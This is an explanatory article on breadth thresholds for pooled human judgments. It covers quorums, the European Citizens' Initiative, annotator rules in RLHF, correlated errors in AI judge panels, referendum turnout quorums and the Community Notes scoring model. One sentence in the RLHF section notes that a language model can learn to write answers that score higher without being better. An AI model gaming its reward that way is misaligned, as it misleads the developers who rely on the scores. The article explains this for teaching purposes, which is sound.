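# Breadth thresholds for acting on aggregated human judgments

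## What is a breadth threshold, and what is it for?

A breadth threshold is a rule that a pooled human judgment has no effect until a minimum number of people, or a minimum diversity of people, has contributed to it. The most familiar example is the quorum, the number of members who must take part before an assembly's vote is binding. A newer example is Community Notes on the social network X, formerly Twitter, which shows a user-written correction under a post only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. AI companies pay people to judge which of two answers is better, and they have to decide how many people, and which people, must judge each pair before the result is used in training.

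A complete rule specifies who may contribute, three thresholds, and a default outcome. The count threshold sets a minimum number of contributors, and the diversity threshold sets a minimum spread of contributors across groups, regions or viewpoints. The agreement threshold sets the share or score of approval that the judgment must reach, either among all contributors pooled or within each group. The default outcome is what happens when the contributors fall short, such as no correction appearing, the law staying as it was, or the label going unused. Designers tend to argue about the numbers and forget the default, although a strict rule may produce its default far more often than any other outcome.

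### The European Citizens' Initiative

The European Union has used a rule of this kind since 2012, and all its numbers are public. The European Citizens' Initiative lets citizens invite the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law. The underlying treaty clause requires at least a million citizens from "a significant number of Member States", and EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2019/788 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines that phrase numerically.

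Any EU citizen old enough to vote in European elections may sign a European Citizens' Initiative once, and a member state may lower the age to 16. Organisers have twelve months to collect a million signatures. They must also reach a national minimum in at least a quarter of the member states, currently seven of 27. Each country's minimum is its number of seats in the European Parliament multiplied by the Parliament's total seats, currently 720. The minimum is 69,120 for Germany, which has 96 seats, and 4,320 for Malta, which has six. Each signature counts for the signer's country of nationality, wherever the signer lives. The Commission closes the initiative and publishes a notice if the organisers fall short. Organisers who succeed get a meeting, a public hearing and a reasoned reply within six months, but the Commission does not have to propose anything.

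There is no agreement threshold here. Citizens can only sign or stay silent, so someone who thinks the proposal is terrible cannot register opposition.

A campaign about EU funding for regions with national minorities passed the count threshold but nearly failed to get enough signatures in enough countries. In May 2020, a day before the deadline, the organisers had the required million signatures but still needed more from four other countries, according to Daily News Hungary's *Szekler Council collects 1 million signatures for ethno-regions*. They then got an extra year because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *Cohesion Policy for the Equality of the Regions* reports that they finished with about 1.27 million valid signatures and met the minimums in eight member states. In September 2025 the Commission replied that no new legislation was necessary.

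So the diversity threshold forced the organisers to find supporters outside Hungary, where the campaign was strongest, but it didn't require many. By the organisers' own figures, 826,826 of the valid signatures, about 65%, were Hungarian (Szekler National Council, 2021). That was more than fifty times Hungary's minimum at the time, which was 15,750 according to the older figures listed in the European Citizens' Initiative's *Minimum numbers of signatories for initiatives registered on or after 16/07/2024*. Current law would allow a far more lopsided distribution. An initiative would be valid with 969,040 German signatures plus the bare minimums from Malta, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Estonia, Latvia and Slovenia, which total 30,960.

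Franzoso (2025), in *Assessing the potential and challenges of the European Citizens' Initiative*, finds that successful campaigns often rely on strong support in a few populous countries. Stop Vivisection, a campaign against animal testing, collected 690,000 of its signatures in Italy. Right2Water, a campaign for a right to water, collected 1,236,455 in Germany. A campaign for a basic income that spread its effort thinly across many countries struggled to meet the thresholds. However, Stop Destroying Videogames cleared the rule by a wide margin, meeting the minimums in 24 member states, according to the European Citizens' Initiative website.

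### Four purposes

People adopt breadth thresholds to reduce random error, to stop one faction from deciding for everyone, to keep out fake participants, and to make a decision legitimate. A threshold that suits one purpose can be useless for another.

One person judging one thing may misread it, hurry, or have odd tastes, and averaging over several independent people cancels some of that random error. A million people is far more than this requires. A random sample of about 1,000 already gives the share of a population that supports a proposal to within roughly three percentage points. The people who sign an initiative are volunteers recruited by campaigners, so even a million signatures can't provide an estimate of that share, and the threshold must serve some purpose other than accuracy.

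A faction is a group whose members lean the same way and turn up together. Raising the number of people required does little to stop a large faction, but a diversity threshold can help if it divides people along the line that matters. The citizens' initiative divides them by nationality, which stops a purely national campaign but not a faction with members across countries. The list of 14 successful initiatives from the European Citizens' Initiative Forum (2026) includes One of Us, a campaign to end EU funding for activities that destroy human embryos, and My Voice, My Choice, a campaign for access to abortion. Both collected their million signatures and met the minimums in seven countries, though presumably very few people signed both. The rules did not require either initiative to show support from people with different opinions.

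A count threshold deters attackers from inventing participants only where inventing a person is hard. For the citizens' initiative, national authorities check the signatures, by random sample if they choose, and in the minority-regions campaign they found almost 11% invalid. Not all of those were fraud; the campaign chief expected some people to have made mistakes or signed twice. The checks also put off honest people. In the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2023)787* (2023), organisers named citizens' reluctance to hand over personal data among their most common difficulties, along with finding partners in seven countries. On a website where new accounts are free, one person with a script may submit a hundred ratings, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. A diversity threshold also fails there if the attacker can choose which group each account appears to belong to.

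Legitimacy concerns whether the people who must live with a decision have reason to accept it, including those who would have decided otherwise. A panel of twenty toxicologists might well judge a pesticide better than a million signatories would, but it couldn't claim to speak for Europe. The Forum gives this sort of reason for the national minimums, which exist "to ensure broad support across the EU". That reason explains why a rule with no statistical merit can still be sensible. The rule also has a considerable drawback, since it can stop initiatives that are well supported. Friends of Europe's *European Citizens' Initiatives* counts 127 registered initiatives, of which 14 met the requirements. Some of the others had little support to begin with, and some probably had plenty but ran out of money or foreign partners, though the totals don't show how many fell into each group.

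### How human feedback trains an AI model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. That makes it fluent without making it helpful or safe, so developers train it further. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Preference data consist of thousands of records, each made by a person who reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The record holds the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many models. The prompt asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

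Developers then train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person chooses A over B is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and at two points it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, so a score is only meaningful relative to other scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

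In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the language model can otherwise learn to write answers that score higher without being better. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, but they still depend on the same human choices.

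Two features of this process make breadth matter. In the basic version, each recorded comparison carries the same weight, whether one hurried rater produced it or twelve careful ones agreed on it. The reward model also scores vast numbers of answers that no person ever reads, so any leaning the raters share can affect many of those scores. Raters do have leanings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that preference labels are judgments people make under instructions, time pressure and cultural context. Two reasonable raters may disagree, and a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

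Labels now come from AI models and from programs that can check an answer, as well as from human raters. A program can check whether a piece of code passes its tests, so that judgment doesn't require a minimum number of raters. Breadth thresholds matter mainly for questions that no program can check, such as whether a joke is offensive or how a model should handle a political dispute.

### Where a threshold could enter

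A developer can apply a breadth threshold to each item, to a whole dataset, or to a decision to change a model.

Rules for each item are common, but they are mostly thresholds for the number of annotators or how much they agree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends three annotators per pair and discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. When three people choose between two answers, a two-to-one split is only 67% agreement, so in practice all three must agree. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for text, images and other media, the researchers removed 15% of their samples because the annotators reached no consensus. *OSReward* (2026), which concerns AI agents that operate computers, keeps contested items. Three people label each recording of an agent at work, and disagreements go to senior reviewers, which takes more labour.

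None of these item rules includes a diversity threshold. A small group of PhD students labelled the *Omni-Reward* data, and six computer-science graduate students labelled the *OSReward* recordings. That seems right for *OSReward*, since whether an agent completed its task is largely a matter of fact and knowing the software helps. On questions of taste, three people with similar backgrounds may agree simply because they are similar, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

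A breadth threshold can apply to a whole dataset instead of to each item. For example, a developer might require 1,000 raters from at least 20 countries, with no country supplying more than a fifth of the comparisons. This would keep one country's tastes from dominating the reward model. But each pair could still have just one rater, so individual labels would stay as noisy as before.

A rule for decisions most closely resembles the citizens' initiative. For example, a company might promise to change how its model discusses abortion only after a representative group of some minimum size has considered the question and a set share of its members has approved the change.

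Which of these rules makes sense depends on why the developer is asking people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may hold some authority over the system, as a kind of "mini-legislature" for the public. Coyne says this last role requires the annotators to be a random or representative group and the designers to consent to being overruled.

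When annotators are extending the designers' views or reporting a fact, there is one correct answer, so agreement is a good sign and disagreement is noise. Coyne argues that agreement checks are out of place when annotators represent a population, because a divided public should produce divided labels. The textbook rule of discarding disputed pairs therefore helps with random error but works against legitimacy. Who should be selected also depends on the annotators' role. A developer who wants facts may exclude everyone without expertise, but doing so would defeat the purpose if the developer wants the labels to carry the population's authority.

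### Twelve ratings

Suppose a prompt asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Answer A recommends a ban, and answer B sets out the arguments on each side. The developer has twelve ratings from people in three regions, and its rule is to use a label only if at least ten people have rated the pair, at least three of them come from each region, and at least 70% of all raters prefer the same answer.

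| Region | Ratings | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| South | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| East | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 12 | 9 | 3 |

Twelve ratings pass the count threshold, and nine of the twelve agree, so the pair also passes the agreement threshold at 75%. It fails the diversity threshold because South and East have one rater each. The default outcome applies, so the label "A is better" stays out of training.

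The developer can drop the pair or look for two more raters in the South and two in the East. If all four prefer A, the total becomes 13 out of 16, or 81%, and the developer adds the label to the training data. If all four prefer B, support for A falls to nine out of 16, or 56%, and the label fails on agreement. With the count threshold alone, the developer would have trained on "A is better" without learning what these four raters preferred.

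The result also depends on the agreement threshold. If the developer required 70% agreement within each region, the label would fail even if all four newcomers preferred A, because only two of the three raters in each of South and East would prefer it. This stricter rule protects better against a Northern majority, but it lets a single rater in the South block a label that 13 of 16 people support.

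## How many people are enough, and can a minimum backfire?

The minimum of ten raters in the car-ban example was arbitrary. A better number depends on how often people are wrong and on whether they tend to be wrong together. It also depends on whether people who know about the minimum can exploit it by declining to rate.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for large groups in 1785. His theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each person has the same chance p of choosing the correct answer, people choose independently, and the group adopts the majority's choice. If p is above one half, the group's chance of being right rises with its size and approaches 100%. If p is below one half, a larger group does worse, and the best group is a single person.

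For an odd number of people n, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of the chances of every outcome in which more than half are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. With five people who are each right 60% of the time, exactly three are right 34.6% of the time, four 25.9% and all five 7.8%, so a majority is right about 68% of the time.

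| People | p = 0.4 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | 32% | 52% | 68% | 99% |
| 11 | 25% | 53% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 2% | 58% | 98% | over 99.9% |

When each person is right 90% of the time, a majority vote of five people is plenty. At 60%, a majority of eleven gets a quarter of the questions wrong, and it takes about 65 people to reach 95% accuracy. At 51%, a majority of 101 does little better than a coin flip. So a single minimum for every item wastes effort on easy questions and is too low for hard ones. If most people share a misconception, raising the minimum makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

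The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists. Whether a city should ban cars from its centre has no agreed correct answer, so the majority has nothing to converge on. A developer may still want to know what share of some population prefers answer A, in which case the raters are a sample of that population.

### Why four out of five is weak evidence

A sample's share differs from the population's share by chance. The typical size of the difference is the standard error, √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share and n is the number of randomly chosen raters. A developer needs four times as many raters to halve the standard error.

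Suppose four of the first five raters prefer A. The share is 80%, but the standard error is about 18 percentage points. Even if the population is evenly split, five randomly chosen people will divide 4–1 or 5–0, in either direction, 37.5% of the time. If 80 of 100 raters prefer A, the share is the same but the standard error is four points.

Instead of fixing a minimum number, a developer can calculate a lower confidence bound, which is roughly the smallest population share that the ratings leave plausible. A common formula, the Wilson bound, works reasonably well for small samples:

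lower bound = [s + z²/2n − z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Setting z to 1.96 gives the lower end of a 95% interval. The developer could then use a label only when that lower end is above 50%.

| Ratings for A | Share | Lower bound | Use the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% | No |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% | Yes |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% | No |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% | Yes |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% | No |
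| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50.2% | Yes |

This test combines a count threshold and an agreement threshold. Five people are enough if they all agree, while a 60% majority needs about a hundred people. The car-ban label, with nine of twelve ratings for A, has a lower bound of 47% and would have failed. But the formula treats the raters as random draws from the population. If nearly all of them come from the North, it gives a precise estimate of Northern opinion, so the developer still needs a diversity threshold.

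The bound is also designed to be calculated once, on a sample whose size the developer chose in advance. Recalculating it after every rating and stopping at the first favourable result makes a false favourable result more likely. With a nominal error rate of 5%, checking at five evenly spaced points raises the real rate to about 14%, and checking at ten raises it to about 19%.

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a stopping rule that allows a check after every observation. Suppose a developer wants to know whether 60% of a population prefer A or 60% prefer B. A vote for A is 1.5 times as likely in the first case (0.6/0.4), so it multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.5, and a vote for B divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, and a lead of d votes gives odds of 1.5^d to 1. Four votes out of five is a lead of three, or odds of about 3.4 to 1. To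 keep the error rate below 5%, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes a lead of eight.

If 60% of people prefer A, this rule stops after 37 ratings on average and picks A 96% of the time. A fixed-size panel would need about 75 ratings to be as accurate. If 80% prefer A, the average falls to about 13. If people are evenly split, the rule takes 64 ratings on average and then picks a winner by chance, so a developer also needs to set a maximum number of ratings and a default outcome for items that reach it. How disputed real items are has to be measured, and several research groups have studied how many ratings an AI test item needs.

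### Raters who make the same mistakes

These calculations all assume independent raters. But real raters may read the same misleading sentence, follow the same ambiguous instructions or share a prejudice, and averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares.

Suppose each of n raters makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The variance of their average contains n terms for the individual raters and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs:

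Variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent raters has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of raters, the number of independent raters who would carry the same information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between raters (ρ) is 0.1, ten raters are equivalent to about five independent ones, a hundred to about nine, and a thousand to 9.9. The equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten here. Someone reading through the ratings might not notice a correlation this small.

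This gives a purely statistical reason for a diversity threshold. A hundred raters in ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group and none between groups, are equivalent to about 53 independent raters. If all hundred came from a single group, they would be equivalent to about nine. The benefit depends on the groups making different mistakes, which a developer can't assume from the groups' names.

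Shared mistakes also limit the accuracy gains that the jury theorem predicts for larger groups. If one question in five misleads everybody, and each person is independently right 75% of the time on the others, then each person is right 60% of the time overall. A majority of these people can't be right more than 80% of the time, however large the group. If each person were right 60% of the time and all their errors were independent, a majority of 101 people would be right 98% of the time.

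AI judges are an extreme case. Some developers get labels from a panel of language models, hoping that the models' errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to classify the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

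The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more such judges could raise that number only to about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the pairs they agreed on, so a developer who treated unanimity as near-certainty would be badly mistaken.

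Choosing judges from different companies did not make them independent. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different developers, and a panel of the best model from each of the seven developers was worth only 1.93 independent votes. A diversity threshold based on developer therefore separates judges by the wrong attribute.

Part of the correlation may come from how errors are defined. Where people are divided, nine models that choose a sensible minority reading count as nine shared mistakes. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 judges. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth about twice as many, between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of questions. That estimate comes from drawing labels at random from each question's pool of 100, so ten people recruited from one office could easily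 do worse.

Newer models have the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers where the correct choice was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. A mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models (91.5% against 93.3%).

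So the effective number measures how much independent information a panel adds, and a developer shouldn't use it to predict how often the majority will be right. On the imaginary questions that mislead everybody, the majority of a five-person panel would be right 72% of the time, compared with 68% for five independent people with the same individual accuracy, even though the panel's errors are strongly correlated. The correlation makes the majority less accurate than that of an independent panel only when the panels are larger.

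Correlated votes distort claims about which AI system is better. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 questions and compared two ways of analysing ten judges' votes on each. Treating all 1,000 votes as independent produced a statistically significant result in 79% of the sets, while treating each question as one observation did so in 52%. Both analyses used the same votes, so a minimum vote count would not have distinguished them.

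### When staying home defeats a proposal

Statistical arguments start from a fixed set of contributors. In a referendum, people choose whether to vote, and a minimum changes what they gain by voting.

Suppose an electorate of 100 has a turnout quorum of 50. Forty people support a proposal, fifteen oppose it, and the rest don't care enough to vote. If both sides vote, turnout is 55 and the proposal passes by 40 to 15. But if just six opponents stay home, turnout falls to 49 and the proposal fails. The opponents can therefore defeat the proposal by abstaining, because their abstentions are added to those of the people who never intended to vote.

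The best strategy for opponents of a proposal isn't always obvious. If they expect to be in the majority, they can vote it down. If they misjudge the turnout and abstain, it may pass with hardly any votes against it. They have to guess whether voting or abstaining is more likely to be a mistake.

*Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) models a referendum with a quorum as a contest between two parties that spend money to get their supporters to vote. In its numerical example, the parties start with equal chances of popular support, and each values victory at four units of money.

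| Turnout quorum | Spending against reform | Spending for reform | Expected turnout | Chance that reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With a quorum of 25%, the party opposing reform stops campaigning and hopes for low turnout. The other party spends more, but not enough to make up for the opponents who stay home, and expected turnout falls from 50% to 31%. The reform becomes slightly more likely to pass, because it wins whenever its own supporters meet the quorum. With a quorum of 40%, expected turnout is 35%, which misses the quorum, even though it would be 50% without one. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the quorum paradox.

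The last row is an artefact of assuming that nobody votes unless a party persuades them to. Many people vote out of duty, so a real quorum of 50% wouldn't reduce turnout to zero. But the incentive in the middle rows doesn't depend on that assumption.

They conclude that a government that wants a certain turnout should set the quorum at less than half of it. In their example, the quorum for a target of 40% is 12%. Zwart (2007), in *Fixing the quorum*, uses a different model and reaches a similar view, that when designers don't know the best quorum, setting it too high generally does more harm than setting it too low.

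### What happened in real referendums

Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout*, examined every referendum held between 1970 and 2007 in the countries that then made up the European Union. They found that a turnout quorum increased abstention by more than ten percentage points. Countries with quorums may differ from the others in ways that also affect turnout, so the comparison can't establish the exact size of the effect. The finding is still consistent with the theory, and is evidence against the usual hope that a quorum will encourage people to vote.

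In 1997 the US state of Oregon introduced a 50% turnout quorum for local property-tax measures. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a count of 1,117 measures, of which 141 failed because of the quorum. Half of those 141 would have passed if just enough extra people had voted to meet the quorum, even if all of them had voted No. In those cases, opponents did more to defeat the measure by staying home than they could have done by voting.

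Italy has had this problem for decades. Its constitution lets voters repeal a law by referendum only if a majority of those eligible take part, as International IDEA's *Quorum requirements for a referendum to be valid* sets out. In April 1999, 91.5% of valid votes favoured a change to the electoral system, but turnout was 49.6%, about 207,000 voters short in an electorate of 49 million. If that many more opponents had voted No, the change would have passed easily.

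In June 2025 Italians voted on four proposals about labour law and one to cut the time foreigners must live in Italy before applying for citizenship from ten years to five. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni encouraged the public not to vote (Shelton, 2025, *Italy*). She visited a polling station in Rome but chose not to vote (RTÉ, 2025). Between 86% and 88% of voters supported each labour proposal and about 65% supported the citizenship proposal, but all five failed because turnout was only about 30%.

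Nobody knows how the 70% who stayed home would have voted, so we can't conclude that the boycott defeated a popular majority. Turnout was twenty points short of the quorum, which suggests that many of them may not have cared. Because the quorum made indifference indistinguishable from opposition, both sides could claim the absentees' support.

A referendum nine months later, in March 2026, had no turnout quorum, so opponents of the Meloni government's constitutional reform of the judiciary had to vote to defeat it. Voters rejected the reform, with 53.75% voting No, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *The results of the confirmatory Constitutional Referendum on Justice*. Turnout was 55.7% (Verfassungsblog, *No, Grazie*, 2026). The higher turnout fits the theory but doesn't prove that removing a quorum brings people out, because the issue was different and the vote had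 become a test of the government.

A boycott can also expose people's views, because if nearly all opponents stay home, anyone seen entering a polling station is probably a supporter. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães warn in a second paper, *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes* (2010), that quorums can compromise the secrecy of the vote in this way.

### Counting approvals instead

An approval quorum sets a minimum number of Yes votes instead of a minimum turnout. Suppose a proposal in the electorate of 100 needs a majority and at least 30 Yes votes. With 40 Yes votes, it passes whether or not the fifteen opponents vote. A No vote can never help the proposal reach the quorum, so voting can only help the opponents' side.

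Maniquet and Morelli (2013), in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, study voters who don't know exactly how many others will vote. They prove that under an approval quorum, voting for the option one prefers is never worse than abstaining and is sometimes better. Under a turnout quorum, an opponent's vote could either defeat the proposal or help it pass by raising turnout to the minimum, and they show that the second is more likely. They argue that an approval quorum is better even for a government that wants high participation.

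Herrera and Mattozzi disagree with Maniquet and Morelli, saying that their own results for turnout quorums carry over to approval quorums. The two papers model different decisions. Maniquet and Morelli consider a single voter, who has no strategic reason to stay home once only Yes votes count. Herrera and Mattozzi consider a party deciding whether to pay for a campaign. Even with an approval quorum, a party that expects the Yes side to fall short may decide not to campaign, and its supporters may then stay home because nobody has mobilised them.

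Experiments suggest that the rules do differ in their effects, but that the difference depends on why people vote. For *What are the best quorum rules?*, Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019) recruited 216 students in Heidelberg to vote for money in groups of nine. The computer assigned each student to support either change or the status quo, and the students stated how much they would pay, from 0 to 100 points, to cast a vote. Each member of the winning side earned 425 points. Everyone who voted also received 25 points, to represent the satisfaction of doing one's duty.

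When status-quo supporters expected to be in a narrow minority, they would pay an average of 46 points to vote with no quorum, 43 with an approval quorum of three, and only 25 with a turnout quorum of four. The turnout quorum also moved results away from what most of the group wanted. It made the status quo 11 percentage points more likely to win when six of nine students favoured change, and 5 percentage points less likely to win when six favoured the status quo.

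An earlier experiment by the same researchers, Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2015), offered no reward for voting. Both kinds of quorum reduced participation, but the turnout quorum reduced it more. So an approval quorum seems to work best where a fair number of people will vote whatever their chances of winning. In a group of nine, a single vote often decides the result, so voting strategically is more worthwhile than it would be among millions. But real electorates have parties and churches to coordinate a boycott, and the students had no such help.

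An approval quorum also has drawbacks. In the 2019 experiment, it made the status quo about four percentage points more likely to win, whichever side had the majority. It can also block a proposal that few voters oppose. With a quorum of 40 Yes votes, for example, a proposal fails if 39 people vote for it and 5 vote against. The share of the vote a proposal needs also depends on turnout. If the quorum is 40% of the electorate, supporters need 80% of the votes when half the electorate turns out, but two thirds when 60% does.

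A low approval quorum creates the opposite problem, since a small, enthusiastic group can change the law while everyone else ignores the vote. In Italy's 2025 referendums, roughly a quarter of the electorate voted Yes on the labour proposals. That would have met an approval quorum of 20%, but it would seem far too few to someone who thinks a quorum should show that the public as a whole took an interest. The government's supporters might not have stayed home under such a rule, though.

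The same incentives can arise when people rate AI answers, if the raters know the rule, care about the result and can choose what to rate. Volunteers can boycott an item, but paid annotators who must rate every item they receive have little opportunity to do so. In the car-ban example, suppose three of the four extra raters prefer A and the fourth, a Southerner, prefers B. If the fourth person rates the pair, A has 12 of 16 ratings, or 75%, and the label enters the training data. If that person stays away, the South has only two of its three required raters and the developer can't use the label. Requiring at least one rating in favour of A from each region, instead of three ratings of any kind, would remove the advantage of staying away, but it would also let a single Southerner stand for the whole region.

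## How does Community Notes decide that enough different people agree?

In the car-ban example, the developer knew which region each rater came from. Community Notes has no such labels, so its algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings alone. It then checks whether a note has more support than those viewpoints would predict.

Contributors are X users who have signed up to write and rate notes. When one of them writes a note on a post, others rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Every note starts as "Needs More Ratings" and keeps that status, hidden from the public, unless the ratings move it to "Helpful" or "Not Helpful". If it reaches "Helpful", X shows it under the post. The status can change for two weeks and then locks, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). Anyone can check the results by running the scoring program,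 which X links to on its *Open-source code* page, on the public ratings.

### The pilot counted votes

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot for Twitter users in the United States. At first a note needed at least three ratings, and at least half of them had to be "helpful." Early in the pilot, Twitter raised the minimum to five ratings and the required share of "helpful" ratings to 84%.

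The new thresholds were much stricter than the old ones. Under the old ones, a note with three ratings could pass with two helpful votes, so a note that split contributors evenly had a 50% chance of passing on its first three ratings. Under the new ones, a note with five ratings needed all five to be helpful, because four out of five is only 80%. An evenly split note had about a 3% chance of that.

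Neither version did much to stop a single faction from getting a note shown. Five like-minded people could do it, and so could 85 people on one side of an argument against 15 on the other. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who worked at Twitter, acknowledge in *Birdwatch* that outside researchers found the 84% rule could be vulnerable to coordinated abuse. Their paper describes the replacement, which is still the core of Community Notes.

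### The four parts of a rating

The replacement is a statistical model that tries to predict every rating. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and "somewhat helpful", a later addition to the form, counts as 0.5. For rater u and note n, the prediction is:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

The global mean, μ, reflects how generous ratings are overall. The rater intercept, i_u, is higher for people who call most notes helpful and lower for harsh raters. The note intercept, i_n, is the part of a note's appeal that doesn't depend on viewpoint, and it is the note's score.

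The last term accounts for viewpoint. The rater factor, f_u, and the note factor, f_n, place the rater and the note on the same axis. Their product raises the predicted rating if the two factors have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs.

Suppose μ is 0.3, a slightly lenient rater has an intercept of 0.1, and a note has an intercept of 0.2 and a factor of 0.4. If the rater's factor is 0.5, the predicted rating is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8. For an equally lenient rater with a factor of −0.5, it is 0.4. Because the model predicts a lower rating from the second rater, a helpful rating from that rater is more informative than one from the first.

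None of these values is known in advance. The fitting program starts with rough guesses, compares its predictions with the real ratings, and adjusts all the values a little at a time. It tries to minimise the squared errors plus a penalty on large values:

Σ (rating − prediction)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

Penalties like these are common in statistics because they prevent extreme estimates based on a handful of observations. Unusually, the penalty on intercepts here is five times the penalty on factors. When viewpoint can explain a set of ratings, explaining them that way therefore adds less to the total penalty than giving the note a high intercept. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier intercept penalty because they thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one.

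The program gives similar factors to people who rate the same notes the same way, and very different factors to people who keep disagreeing, without being told who is on the left or the right. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the signs are arbitrary, because reversing the sign of every factor would leave all the predictions unchanged. In practice the axis is largely political. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) compared it with separate data on ideology in 13 countries and found that it matches a left–right divide.

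A note becomes Helpful when its intercept reaches about 0.40, and X withdraws it if the intercept later falls below 0.39. The gap keeps a note's status from changing back and forth each time a rating slightly shifts its score. In the 2022 design, a note became Not Helpful at −0.08 or lower, and notes between the two thresholds stayed at Needs More Ratings. Researchers who replicate the core model still use 0.40 and −0.08, as in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

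### Why more votes from one side don't help

A simplified example shows how the penalties create a diversity threshold. Suppose the global mean and the rater intercept add up to 0.4 for everyone. A helpful rating then leaves 0.6 for the note's intercept and factor to explain, and an unhelpful rating leaves −0.4. Suppose also that the raters' positions are already known, and that the penalty weights are 3 on the note's intercept and 0.6 on its factor. These weights are illustrative, but they keep the five-to-one ratio.

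| Raters and their ratings | Share helpful | Note intercept | Note factor | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at +1, all helpful | 100% | 0.10 | 0.48 | No |
| 9 at +1 and 1 at −1, all helpful | 100% | 0.34 | 0.20 | No |
| 8 at +1 and 2 at −1, all helpful | 100% | 0.41 | 0.11 | Yes |
| 5 at +1 and 5 at −1, all helpful | 100% | 0.46 | 0 | Yes |
| 85 at +1, helpful; 15 at −1, not helpful | 85% | 0.10 | 0.50 | No |

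When all ten raters are at +1, raising the note's intercept and raising its factor have the same effect on every prediction, so only the penalties determine the split between them. The factor's penalty is one-fifth of the intercept's, so the factor ends up five times as large. A thousand more helpful ratings from raters at +1 would still leave the intercept at 0.10.

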